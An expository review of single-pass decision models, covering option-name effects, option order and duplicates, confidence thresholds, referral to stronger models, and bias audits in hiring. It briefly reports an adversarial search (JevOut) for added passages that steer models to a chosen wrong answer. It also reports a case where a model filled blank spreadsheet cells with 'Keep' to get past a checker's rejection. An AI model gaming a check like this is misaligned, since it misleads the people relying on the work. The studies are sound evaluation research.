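In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it knew an answer, either through a new head or by writing a percentage. They hoped the written percentage would work better on new tasks, but early experiments showed no major gains, so they continued with the head and didn't publish a detailed comparison. In Yu and Yao's matched comparison, a new head and the language-model head tied, but the comparison measured the accuracy of typed answers rather than the quality of a written confidence.

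## Where the probabilities break down

The comparisons so far kept each question's wording, options and order fixed. In practice, developers rename, add and reorder options, and the incoming texts change too. Any of these changes can make a model lose its calibration, which recalibration can repair. They can also make it stop ranking right answers above wrong ones. Recalibration can't restore that ranking, so developers have to change the request, the model or its training.

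### Option names and wording

An option usually has a short name, such as "yes", and a definition that states the rule, such as "A human should inspect this run". In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows the name or the definition by swapping the definitions, so that "no" came with the definition of "yes". A model that follows the definitions should choose the same definition as before, even though it now has the other name.

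The swap lowered Jev's AUROC from 0.815 to 0.581 on 1,200 yes/no questions about invoices, security alerts, AI agents and customer service. The table shows how often each model chose a different definition after the swap.

| Option names | Jev | Laya | Open-Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 32.5% | 76.9% | 19.5% |
| true / false | 31.9% | 49.7% | 47.8% |
| positive / negative | 4.2% | 48.3% | 23.4% |
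| 0 / 1 | 2.1% | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| A / B | 1.7% | 6.0% | 26.0% |

Jev changes at most 1.33% of its answers when the same request is repeated, so chance explains very little of the effect of "yes" and "no".

Laya and Open-Jev are open encoders, so every token can use information from the whole text. Laya scores an option from a marker token placed beside it, while Open-Jev averages the hidden states of all the words in the name and definition. Sun and colleagues suggest that averaging gives a one-word name less influence, which could explain Open-Jev's lower figure for "yes" and "no". But "true" and "false" affected both models almost equally, and Open-Jev changed far more answers than Laya with A and B. Open-Jev was also less accurate before the swap, and a model that tends to choose the same definition whatever the text says will change few answers.

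The swap damaged Laya differently depending on the names. With "yes" and "no", its AUROC fell from 0.938 to 0.232, so it ranked most cases the wrong way round. With "positive" and "negative", almost half the answers changed, but the AUROC fell only from 0.826 to 0.758. Most of the ranking survived, so a new threshold could correct many of the errors.

Option names can cause errors even when they are accurate. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* tested this with generated support tickets whose routing rule appeared only in the option definitions. One Laya model got 74.2% right when the options were called "escalate" and "hold", and 89.3% when they were called A and B.

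The same study traced the problem to one line of code. Laya's software writes each option's name and definition into the model's input. Von's software writes only the definition and uses the name to report the answer. Removing the names from Laya's input made its answers independent of them, with no change to the weights. Adding names to Von's input created the problem, and its accuracy on ordinary classification tasks fell from 85.1% to 22.8% when the names contradicted the definitions. Ordinary language models that scored the option names were also affected, so the effect doesn't require a decision head. Nobody outside TypeSafe knows how Jev's software writes its input, so the cause there could be different.

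Neutral names are a good remedy when the definitions contain the whole rule, but they can hurt when the original names are informative. On the classification tasks, they lowered the Laya model's accuracy from 84.9% to 79.7%. An instruction to ignore the names gained only 1.4 points on the tickets. Developers can check a hosted model without labelled data by sending the same question twice with different names and comparing the probabilities. They can't rely on confidence to reveal the problem. When names and definitions disagreed, the AUROC of the Laya model's confidence for separating right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.81 to 0.24, so its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones.

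Changing the names doesn't help with negated questions. When the researchers put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions, the Laya models and Von kept the same answer on 97% to 98% of them, although the correct answer had reversed. An unmodified Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters kept its answer on 80%. Telling the Laya models and Von to watch for the negation made almost no difference, so it is safest to ask the question in its positive form.

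Smaller changes in wording also affect accuracy. *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (2026) used typed models to predict how people travelled. GPT Decisions matched 51.4% of the recorded choices when asked which option a traveller chose, and 63.9% when asked which option the traveller should choose.

### Added and duplicated options

Suppose the company adds three new teams to the ticket example that are really technical support under other names. Each gets technical support's score of 0.9, while billing keeps its 2.0 and sales its 0.1. The softmax now includes technical support four times:

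$$p_{\text{billing}} = \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0} + 4e^{0.9} + e^{0.1}} = 0.40$$

The billing option had a probability of 0.67 before it was copied, and the four copies now have a combined probability of 0.54. Temperature scaling can't correct this because it treats copies like any other option.

Exact copies of a lower-scoring option can't overtake billing, because they all get the same lower score. Paraphrases get slightly different scores, so one of them may score too high and overtake it. Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, added five paraphrases of one wrong option to each of 100 questions, which lowered the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model that scores each option separately from 96% to 57%.

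Their remedy is a head that reduces the score of any option with near-copies:

$$\tilde z_k = \frac{z_k}{T} - \ln c_k, \qquad c_k = \sum_j S_{kj}^{\gamma}$$

Here $S_{kj}$ is the similarity between the hidden states of options $k$ and $j$. It is 1 for an option compared with itself, and the head sets values below a threshold to zero. A larger exponent $\gamma$ gives less weight to partial similarity. Four exact copies each have $c_k = 4$, so the head subtracts $\ln 4 = 1.39$ from each of their scores. Together they then count as one option, and the probability of billing returns to 0.67.

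The head needs a reliable way to recognise copies. In Laya, the hidden states of even unrelated options had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. Subtracting the average state of a separate collection of options lowered this to 0.46, while paraphrases stayed at 0.93. A threshold of 0.5 can then separate the two groups, though the average for unrelated options is only just below it.

The new head needs no training and raised the small model's accuracy from 57% to 74%. It didn't help Laya, whose accuracy had fallen from 88% to 56%. In Laya, the options influence one another inside the backbone, and in 32 of the 100 questions a paraphrase already scored higher than the right answer before the head was applied. Training adapters and hiding the options from one another raised Laya's accuracy to 74%, but lowered it from 88% to 78% on questions without paraphrases. Ahmmed and Tuhin therefore use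 that version only when two options have very similar wording. The gain was only three points on bank messages, and the head alone didn't help on a harder set where the models were often wrong from the start. With 100 questions per test, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

Jev handles paraphrases better. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) fixed their hypotheses and materials in advance and sent Jev almost 300,000 requests. On questions where Jev split its probability between the right answer and a wrong one, they added a paraphrase of the wrong one. The right answer's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640. If Jev had scored each option separately, it would have fallen to about 0.49.

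Adding an option of any kind tested shifted the odds between the right answer and its main rival by more than random variation did, even when the added option was unrelated and received at most 0.1% of the probability. The shift grew with the length of the list. At 255 options, a typical shift would change a probability of 0.70 to 0.46 or 0.86, so a threshold fitted with one list of options may be wrong for another.

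Rajput and colleagues also asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each option. The resulting probabilities hardly changed when other options were added, but picking the option with the highest probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking an ordinary Choice question did. A single Choice question is therefore better for picking an answer, although separate questions are better for comparing probabilities across lists.

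### The order of options and questions

In most language models, an option's hidden state reflects only the options listed before it, so reordering the options changes the vectors the head uses. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) shuffled the options once per question and counted how many answers changed. The table gives averages over five sets of questions.

| Model | Ordinary answer | Average over rotations | Runoff |
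|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.2% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14.4% | 7.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8% | 11.6% | 0% |
| Laya | 30.6% | 15.4% | 0% |

Laya changed the most answers even though its tokens can attend to both earlier and later text, so one-way attention can't be the only cause. Laya still has information about each option's position, and its options influence one another.

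The probabilities give little warning of this problem. Huang and colleagues measured the probabilities Qwen3-8B gave when it judged each option alone, then shuffled lists of 20 options. When the best option's probability was below 0.8, shuffling changed more than a third of the answers. When it was at least 0.999, shuffling changed 7%. But the confidence from the full list averaged between 93% and 99.5% in all these groups, even where shuffling often changed the answer.

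*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, counting a question as right only if the model answered it correctly in every order tried. By this measure, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options and 44.2% with 151. The test exaggerates the effect of longer lists because the number of orders tried equaled the number of options, so the model had 151 chances to fail instead of 4. Some of the effect is real, though, since with a single shuffle, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that changed rose from 4.7% with 2 options to 17.0% with 20.

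Simple corrections did little. Liu and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each position in the list, but this made no difference. The problem therefore isn't just a general preference for the first option. Showing the model each training question with its options in several orders reduced the gap between average and worst-case accuracy only from 10.4 to 9.8 points.

Averaging over rotations, so that each option takes every position once, roughly halved the number of changed answers in the table. But it needs one pass per option, and the result still depends on the starting order. Huang and colleagues' method, Runoff, first scores each option alone and keeps at least the best three. It then ranks these by score and compares them in every rotation of that ranking. The caller's order therefore can't affect the answer, though the answer may still change if the model responds differently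 to identical requests, as Jev sometimes does. Compared with ordinary answering, Runoff's average accuracy was 2.3 points higher for Qwen3-8B and 0.8 points lower for Gemma. It did worse than averaging over rotations on reasoning questions, where its first step more often discarded the right option.

A solution that takes less computation is to build the model so that the order of options can't matter. In tree attention, the model processes each option using the shared text and that option's own words, but not the other options, and all options start at the same position. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way, and in a single pass it matched the ordinary version's average accuracy of 67.9%. Applying tree attention to the ordinary version without retraining lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Antunes and colleagues also designed their model so that the order of options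 can't affect its answers.

Hiding the options from one another in the backbone can make duplicates a bigger problem, because two identical options are scored separately and the softmax counts both. Rajput and colleagues found this kind of dilution in Kev-4B, which they describe as scoring each option independently. Yet Liu and colleagues found that Kev-4B's accuracy averaged 68.9% and fell to 50.2% in the strict test, which shouldn't happen if the options were scored independently. The two studies may have used different versions of the model or different software.

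Reordering the questions can change a model's answers for the same reason, as it did for the 27-billion-parameter model. Delaunay (2026) audited seven open decision models in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* and found that asking several questions together changed some models' answers. Jev keeps its questions separate. When Rajput and colleagues added up to 128 unrelated questions to a request, Jev's average probability for the right answer moved by less than 0.001. With other models, a developer can send each question separately, though this is somewhat slower.

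### Extra context

A background detail that shouldn't affect the right answer can still change a decision. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) added short passages to questions that four systems had answered correctly. For 61% of Jev's decisions and 65% to 73% of the other systems', they found a passage that led to one particular wrong answer.

These rates come from a search for harmful additions, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary text causes errors. In a control test, adding one neutral sentence produced the chosen wrong answer in 2.2% of Jev's decisions and 6% to 8% of the others'. Changes to any other wrong answer didn't count, so the total error rate may be somewhat higher. Recalibration on ordinary texts can't prevent these errors, because the added text gives a wrong option the highest probability.

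### New topics and formats

A probe can work well on one kind of text and fail on another. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's method for separating true statements from false ones. Classifiers trained on plain statements failed to generalise to negated versions of similar statements.

Such a classifier may have learned something that coincides with truth only in its training data. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" contain the same familiar association, but only the first is true. A classifier that detects the association will do well on simple affirmative sentences but fail on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that good results on one dataset are weak evidence that a classifier has found what the model believes. Consistent with this, Orgad and colleagues found in 2024 that error detectors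 trained on one dataset often failed on others.

More recent results look better for ranking than for calibration. Xi and colleagues' probe, trained on trivia, still separated right answers from wrong ones well on two new datasets, but its average expected calibration error (ECE) on new questions was almost four times as high as on trivia. Yax and colleagues' experiments suggest a reason. Far from their training data, their probes mostly tracked how consistently the model favoured one option. On many subjects, consistent answers are more often right, which preserves much of the ranking. But the share of consistent answers that are right varies by subject, so a probability learned on one subject will be too high or too low on another.

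The two losses therefore need different remedies. A small labelled sample from the new subject can correct the level of the probabilities, though the correction may not carry over to the next subject, as with the temperatures fitted to Jev. Restoring a lost ranking usually requires more varied training data, which is how Kadavath and colleagues repaired their trivia-trained head. Neither remedy is sure to work when the task is unclear or its labels are unreliable, as may have been true of the empathy ratings that both Jev and the Claude models got badly wrong.

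### Problems that need several steps

A model that answers in one pass has to finish its calculation within a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only results from earlier layers. If the model writes text, it can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next pass. Tang and Zheng cite earlier studies in which restricting models to a bare answer made them worse at tasks that benefit from written working.

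*SanSi* tests this with chains of statements about who is honest. In a short chain, Omar is honest, Bert vouches for him, and Ben calls Bert a liar. The question is whether the last person tells the truth. Jev was always right with one step, but only 62.5% of the time with three. From six steps on, it did no better than guessing.

The models can fail at arithmetic in the same way. When asked to divide 30,000 by 10 and then by 10 again, two single-pass Qwen3.5 models answered 3,000, with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.87, as if they had divided only once. This is only one example. Jev did well on calculation questions in MMLU, but that is weak evidence against the problem because it may have seen those questions in training.

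The evidence on planning is thinner. Tang and Zheng describe a game in which a decision model chose each move without a separate planner and never saved resources for a later expansion. There was no controlled comparison, so the model may have failed for other reasons.

#### Running the same layers again

SanSi, a decision model from October 2026, gets more computation out of one backbone by running it repeatedly. The backbone is Ouro-1.4B, which was pretrained to send its output back through the same 24 layers. If $F$ stands for those layers and $N$ for the final normalisation, the hidden states after loop $t$ are

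$$h_t = N(F(h_{t-1}))$$

After each loop, a readout turns the last token's hidden state into a probability for each option. Training applies the log loss and the Brier score after every loop, so a user can stop after any of the eight loops. The original weights stay frozen, but training adds about 61 million parameters, nearly all in low-rank adapters that change the hidden states.

The next table shows results on 10,027 test questions from 59 sources. The evidence column gives the chance that a question with its key evidence gets higher confidence than one without it.

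| Model | Relative cost | Accuracy | ECE | Evidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SanSi, 1 loop | 1.0 | 58.4% | 0.105 | 0.835 |
| SanSi, 3 loops | 2.9 | 70.4% | 0.082 | 0.921 |
| SanSi, 8 loops | 7.7 | 72.0% | 0.093 | 0.935 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 1 pass | 2.4 | 73.8% | 0.113 | 0.948 |

The same backbone, trained and run with only one loop, got 58.6% right, so the improvement comes from the loops. They helped least on simple classification (3.1 points over a similar model without loops) and much more on multi-step reasoning (15.1 points). On chains of 9 to 16 statements, longer than any in training, SanSi got 72.6% right. Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the same shorter chains, got 50.0%, no better than guessing.

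Looping improved the probabilities less. Average confidence rose from 0.77 to 0.87 on right answers and from 0.57 to 0.66 on wrong ones, so the gap between them hardly changed. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose only from 0.760 to 0.795. Calibration was best after three loops and then worsened, because confidence kept rising after most answers had stopped changing. Averaging the probabilities from all eight loops, which needed no labels, reduced the ECE from 0.093 to 0.044 with almost no change in accuracy.

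On ordinary questions, a larger model is often a better use of computation. Qwen3.5-4B was more accurate than SanSi with less than a third of the computation, though it used about twice as much memory. Jev, which had different training data, got 78.9% of the test questions right. SanSi can save some computation by using Ouro's built-in stopping rule, which kept full accuracy with an average of 4.5 loops.

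The backbone also has to be pretrained with looping. Adding loops to SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary language model of similar size, did not help. Extra loops also couldn't supply facts that SanSi's backbone had never learned. Running the backbone for 16 loops instead of 8 lowered accuracy to 70.1%.

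## Acting on the probability: thresholds, referral and accountability

Software that receives a probability usually compares it with a threshold. It acts alone on cases above the threshold and sends the rest to a person or a stronger model. The best threshold depends on how harmful mistakes are and how much time and money checks take.

### The threshold rule

Suppose sending a ticket to the wrong team costs the company 20, and having a person check the routing costs 1. If the chosen team has a probability $p$ of being right, acting without a check has an expected cost of $20(1-p)$. A check costs 1 whatever $p$ is, so acting alone is cheaper when

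$$20(1-p) < 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 1-\tfrac{1}{20} = 0.95$$

In general, the threshold is one minus the ratio of the cost of a check to the cost of an error. The ticket about the double charge had a probability of 0.67 for billing. Routing it unchecked has an expected cost of 6.6, which is more than the cost of a check, so a person should look at it.

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which worked out the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject uncertain cases. Applying it only requires knowing which side of the threshold a case falls on, not the exact probability, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains.

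*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes the reviewers' own error rate in the calculation. If the person checking tickets is wrong 3% of the time, the expected loss from a check is 1 + 20 × 0.03 = 1.6, and the threshold falls to 0.92.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Wu and Lim (2026), in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, gave Jev lists of possible next steps for an AI agent. In half the tests, one tempting wrong option was to look for more information, and in the other half it was an irreversible action. Jev's accuracy was about the same in both halves (84% and 83%), but the share of decisions that wrongly chose an irreversible action rose from 1.7% to 10.0% in the second. A company should set a higher threshold for actions it can't undo.

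### When 0.95 doesn't mean 95%

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. They asked Jev to pick the better of two replies when the worse one was written more elaborately. The last two columns apply the ticket example's costs to their results.

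| Jev's confidence | Pairs | Wrong | Cost of accepting all | Cost of checking all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 151 | 26 | 520 | 151 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 215 | 26 | 520 | 215 |
| 0.99 or above | 354 | 5 | 100 | 354 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the company would accept 569 verdicts and pay 620 for the 31 errors among them, which is more than the 569 it would cost to check them all. Raising the threshold to 0.99 lowers the total for these pairs to 315, with 100 for errors and 215 for checks.

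A company can find such a threshold by measuring precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. It sorts labelled cases by confidence and lowers the threshold only while the cases just above it are right at least 95% of the time. This works even if the scores are badly calibrated, as long as higher scores go with higher accuracy. Recalibration would also work, but it requires correcting the whole scale instead of finding one point on it.

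The average precision of everything above the threshold can be misleading. Suppose an error cost 10 instead of 20, so that the required precision was 90%. The pairs at 0.90 or above have a precision of 92% overall, but those between 0.90 and 0.95 are right only 83% of the time, so the company should still check them.

Small samples are another risk. If the true precision near the threshold were 95%, 59 correct answers in a row would occur almost 5% of the time. A company therefore needs about 59 correct answers in a row to be reasonably sure that it meets the requirement.

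No threshold helps when confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Li and colleagues had Jev check 200 general replies for false statements without giving it any reference text. Its confidence averaged 0.91 but separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.498).

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model

In a two-stage system, a cheap model answers the cases where its confidence is high and passes the others to a stronger model or a person. Li and colleagues built one to compare pairs of replies. Jev, the cheap model, judged each pair in both orders, and the software averaged the probabilities. If the average was at least 0.9, Jev's verdict stood. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra decided, without seeing Jev's verdict. Li and colleagues had chosen this threshold in advance, using 96 other pairs.

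| Test | Pairs | Two-stage accuracy | GPT-6 Astra alone | Passed on | Fee, relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1,340 | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench | 270 | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| Live rerun on some of both | 510 | 92.5% | 93.1% | 46.5% | 57.2% |
| Live test on new pairs | 570 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

The first two rows combine answers that Li and colleagues had collected separately. The rerun sent the requests live, and its median response time was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6 alone. Its accuracy was 0.6 points lower than GPT-6's, a difference that could be due to chance. It also saved less than the first two tests combined, because JudgeBench's harder pairs made up 53% of the rerun and only 17% of those tests.

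The last row is the best evidence that the method carries over to new data. Li and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that are hard for Jev, which got only 76.1% right on its own. They set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 using 100 pairs from each of the two new sources and the benchmarks' correct answers. The system then referred most pairs and matched GPT-6, but saved only a quarter of the fee.

They chose those thresholds with a stricter rule than the original, which allowed the two-stage system to lose up to two percentage points of accuracy on the labelled pairs. In simulations, systems chosen under the original rule lost more than two points on other pairs 40% to 50% of the time. The stricter rule required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within two points, which cut the failure rate to about 5% with 96 labels.

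Tang and Zheng's review includes similar savings in text annotation, where two-stage systems built by Ibrahim and Zaki matched a language model at 27% to 56% of its cost. For referral to people, Tang and Zheng cite the crash-report study by Rafe and Das. In that study, reviewing 0.8% of the reports Jev flagged was enough to reach 90% precision across all questions combined, but some individual questions required reviewing up to 72%.

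Referral doesn't reveal confident errors, because nobody checks the cases where the model is confident. A company can find them only by also reviewing a random sample of the decisions its software made alone.

### Mixed results for agents

Wu and Lim used the same idea inside an agent. Jev chose the next step from a list, and a large language model took over when Jev's confidence was below 0.5 or the step required writing. They compared this with using the large model throughout, and with a small language model that decided when to call the large one for help. The table shows results on their own 100 tasks and on 60 tasks from τ²-bench, an outside test of agents that talk to customers.

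| System | Success, own tasks | Large-model calls per task | Success, τ²-bench | Cost per τ²-bench task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 88% | 4.10 | 90.0% | 21.1 cents |
| Small model, then large | 87% | 2.04 | 91.7% | 4.1 cents |
| Jev, then large | 95% | 1.12 | 85.0% | 5.7 cents |

On Wu and Lim's own tasks, Jev's system had the highest success rate, 95%, and made 73% fewer calls to the large model than a system using the large model alone. That 95% was the best result from five thresholds, and the other four gave 88% to 91%. On τ²-bench, Jev's system cost more than the small-model system and succeeded less often, although the differences in success aren't statistically significant. Wu and Lim found no wrong choice of step in any of the 300 τ²-bench runs, so a better way of choosing steps had no errors to correct.

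On another outside benchmark, Jev chose the right software function 98.4% of the time but correctly determined whether any function was needed only 52.0% of the time. Its wrong calls had an average confidence of 0.78, so a threshold of 0.7 would have let some of them through.

### The two stages must make different mistakes

A two-stage system can be more accurate than its stronger model only if the cheap model is sometimes right where the stronger one is wrong. The difference in accuracy between the system and the stronger model alone is

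$$P(\text{kept, only the cheap model right}) - P(\text{kept, only the stronger model right})$$

where "kept" means that the cheap model's answer stood. On 1,500 RewardBench pairs, Jev was right on 60 that GPT-6 missed, and GPT-6 was right on 54 that Jev missed. Jev's errors were mostly among its less confident verdicts, which the system passed on, so the first term was larger.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found much less difference between the models' errors. They had Jev and three cheaper language models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against lists of criteria, and compared the grades with human ones. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong grade 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. Higher-priced models from the same companies gave the same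 wrong grade 95% of the time.

When thresholds were chosen on separate data, no two-stage system that started with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 percentage points on average, and these systems did worse on six of nine sets of texts. But on seven of the nine sets, a two-stage system matched the best language model for less than half its cost. Some of the shared errors may not be errors, because human graders had disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 cases that had several graders.

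The two studies agree about Jev's most confident answers. In Li and colleagues' tests, when Jev's confidence was 1.0, one model was right and the other wrong on only 2 of 2,332 items when Jev was compared with GPT-6. GPT-6 helped on items where Jev was uncertain, especially in mathematics, code and logic, where a model can work out the answer by reasoning. Extra reasoning probably helps less with criteria that people disagree about.

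Low confidence alone is therefore not always a good reason to pass a case on. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best rule depends on the difference between the two models' chances of being right. If an error costs 20 and the stronger model costs 1 to run, passing a case on is worthwhile only when the stronger model's chance of being right is more than 5 percentage points higher. A case that the first model has a 60% chance of getting right therefore isn't worth passing to a second model with a 62% chance. The first model's confidence is enough when the second is about equally accurate on every case, but it can fail when the second is good at only some kinds of case.

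Adding a cheap model as a checker can lower a strong model's success rate. In *When Jev Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Jev check spreadsheets edited by six language models and send back those it rejected. The success rate of GPT-5.4 mini, the weakest of the six, rose from 60.0% to 66.4%, but the rates of the other five fell, with GPT-6.1 Sol dropping from 87.9% to 81.1%. In one case, Jev rejected a correct spreadsheet because some cells were blank, and Sol then filled them with the word "Keep".

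### A number without reasons

Willison objects that Jev gives only a number. If it marks an email as spam, the user can't tell which part of the email was responsible. He hopes nobody will use it to rank job applicants, because the number could hide bias. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that companies already use Jev to score candidates.

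Ordinary chatbots can explain their decisions, but Willison concedes that the explanations aren't guaranteed to be accurate. In forecasting experiments by Sarfati and colleagues, the written reasoning sometimes didn't reflect a large change in the forecast. A written reason can be useful even if it isn't how the model reached its decision. If the stated reason is that a customer was charged twice, a reviewer can check the invoice.

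Willison also notes that thousands of test requests to Jev cost only a few cents, so users can run experiments to look for bias. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on 572 CVs in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*. They changed only the candidate's name, or added a line stating gender, ethnicity or origin, and compared the scores. The largest average difference between groups was 0.37 points on a 100-point scale.

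The tests could detect such a small effect because Jev's scores for an unchanged CV varied by only about 0.5 points between runs. GPT-6 Luna's varied by about 4 points, and rerunning it replaced 30% of the candidates on its five-person shortlists. The tests found no significant bias in Luna's scores, but this much variation could easily hide a bias as small as Jev's.

Such tests have to examine the probabilities as well as the chosen answers. Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked twelve models questions about two people from different social groups, where the text didn't contain the answer. Jev chose "unknown" 99.5% of the time, but the probability it gave to the other answers leaned towards the stereotype. This bias could affect a company that ranks people by probability, even though the chosen answers hardly show it.

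The design of the test also affects the result. Swapping two options changed up to 73% of the choices in the most sensitive of the twelve models, so testers need to try both orders. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested five language models on hiring, lending and medical triage, asking for a rating, a yes/no decision or a ranking, and found that effects of the test's design can be as large as the demographic bias it is meant to measure.

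Tests on many applicants don't explain the decision about one of them. A user can investigate a single case by deleting one sentence at a time and resubmitting the text each time. For a 400-token email with 20 sentences, this would cost about 0.03 cents at Jev's price. The method shows which sentences affect the probability, but it can miss a reason given in two sentences, because deleting one leaves the other. It also can't show whether a sentence that lowered an applicant's score was a fair reason to reject them.
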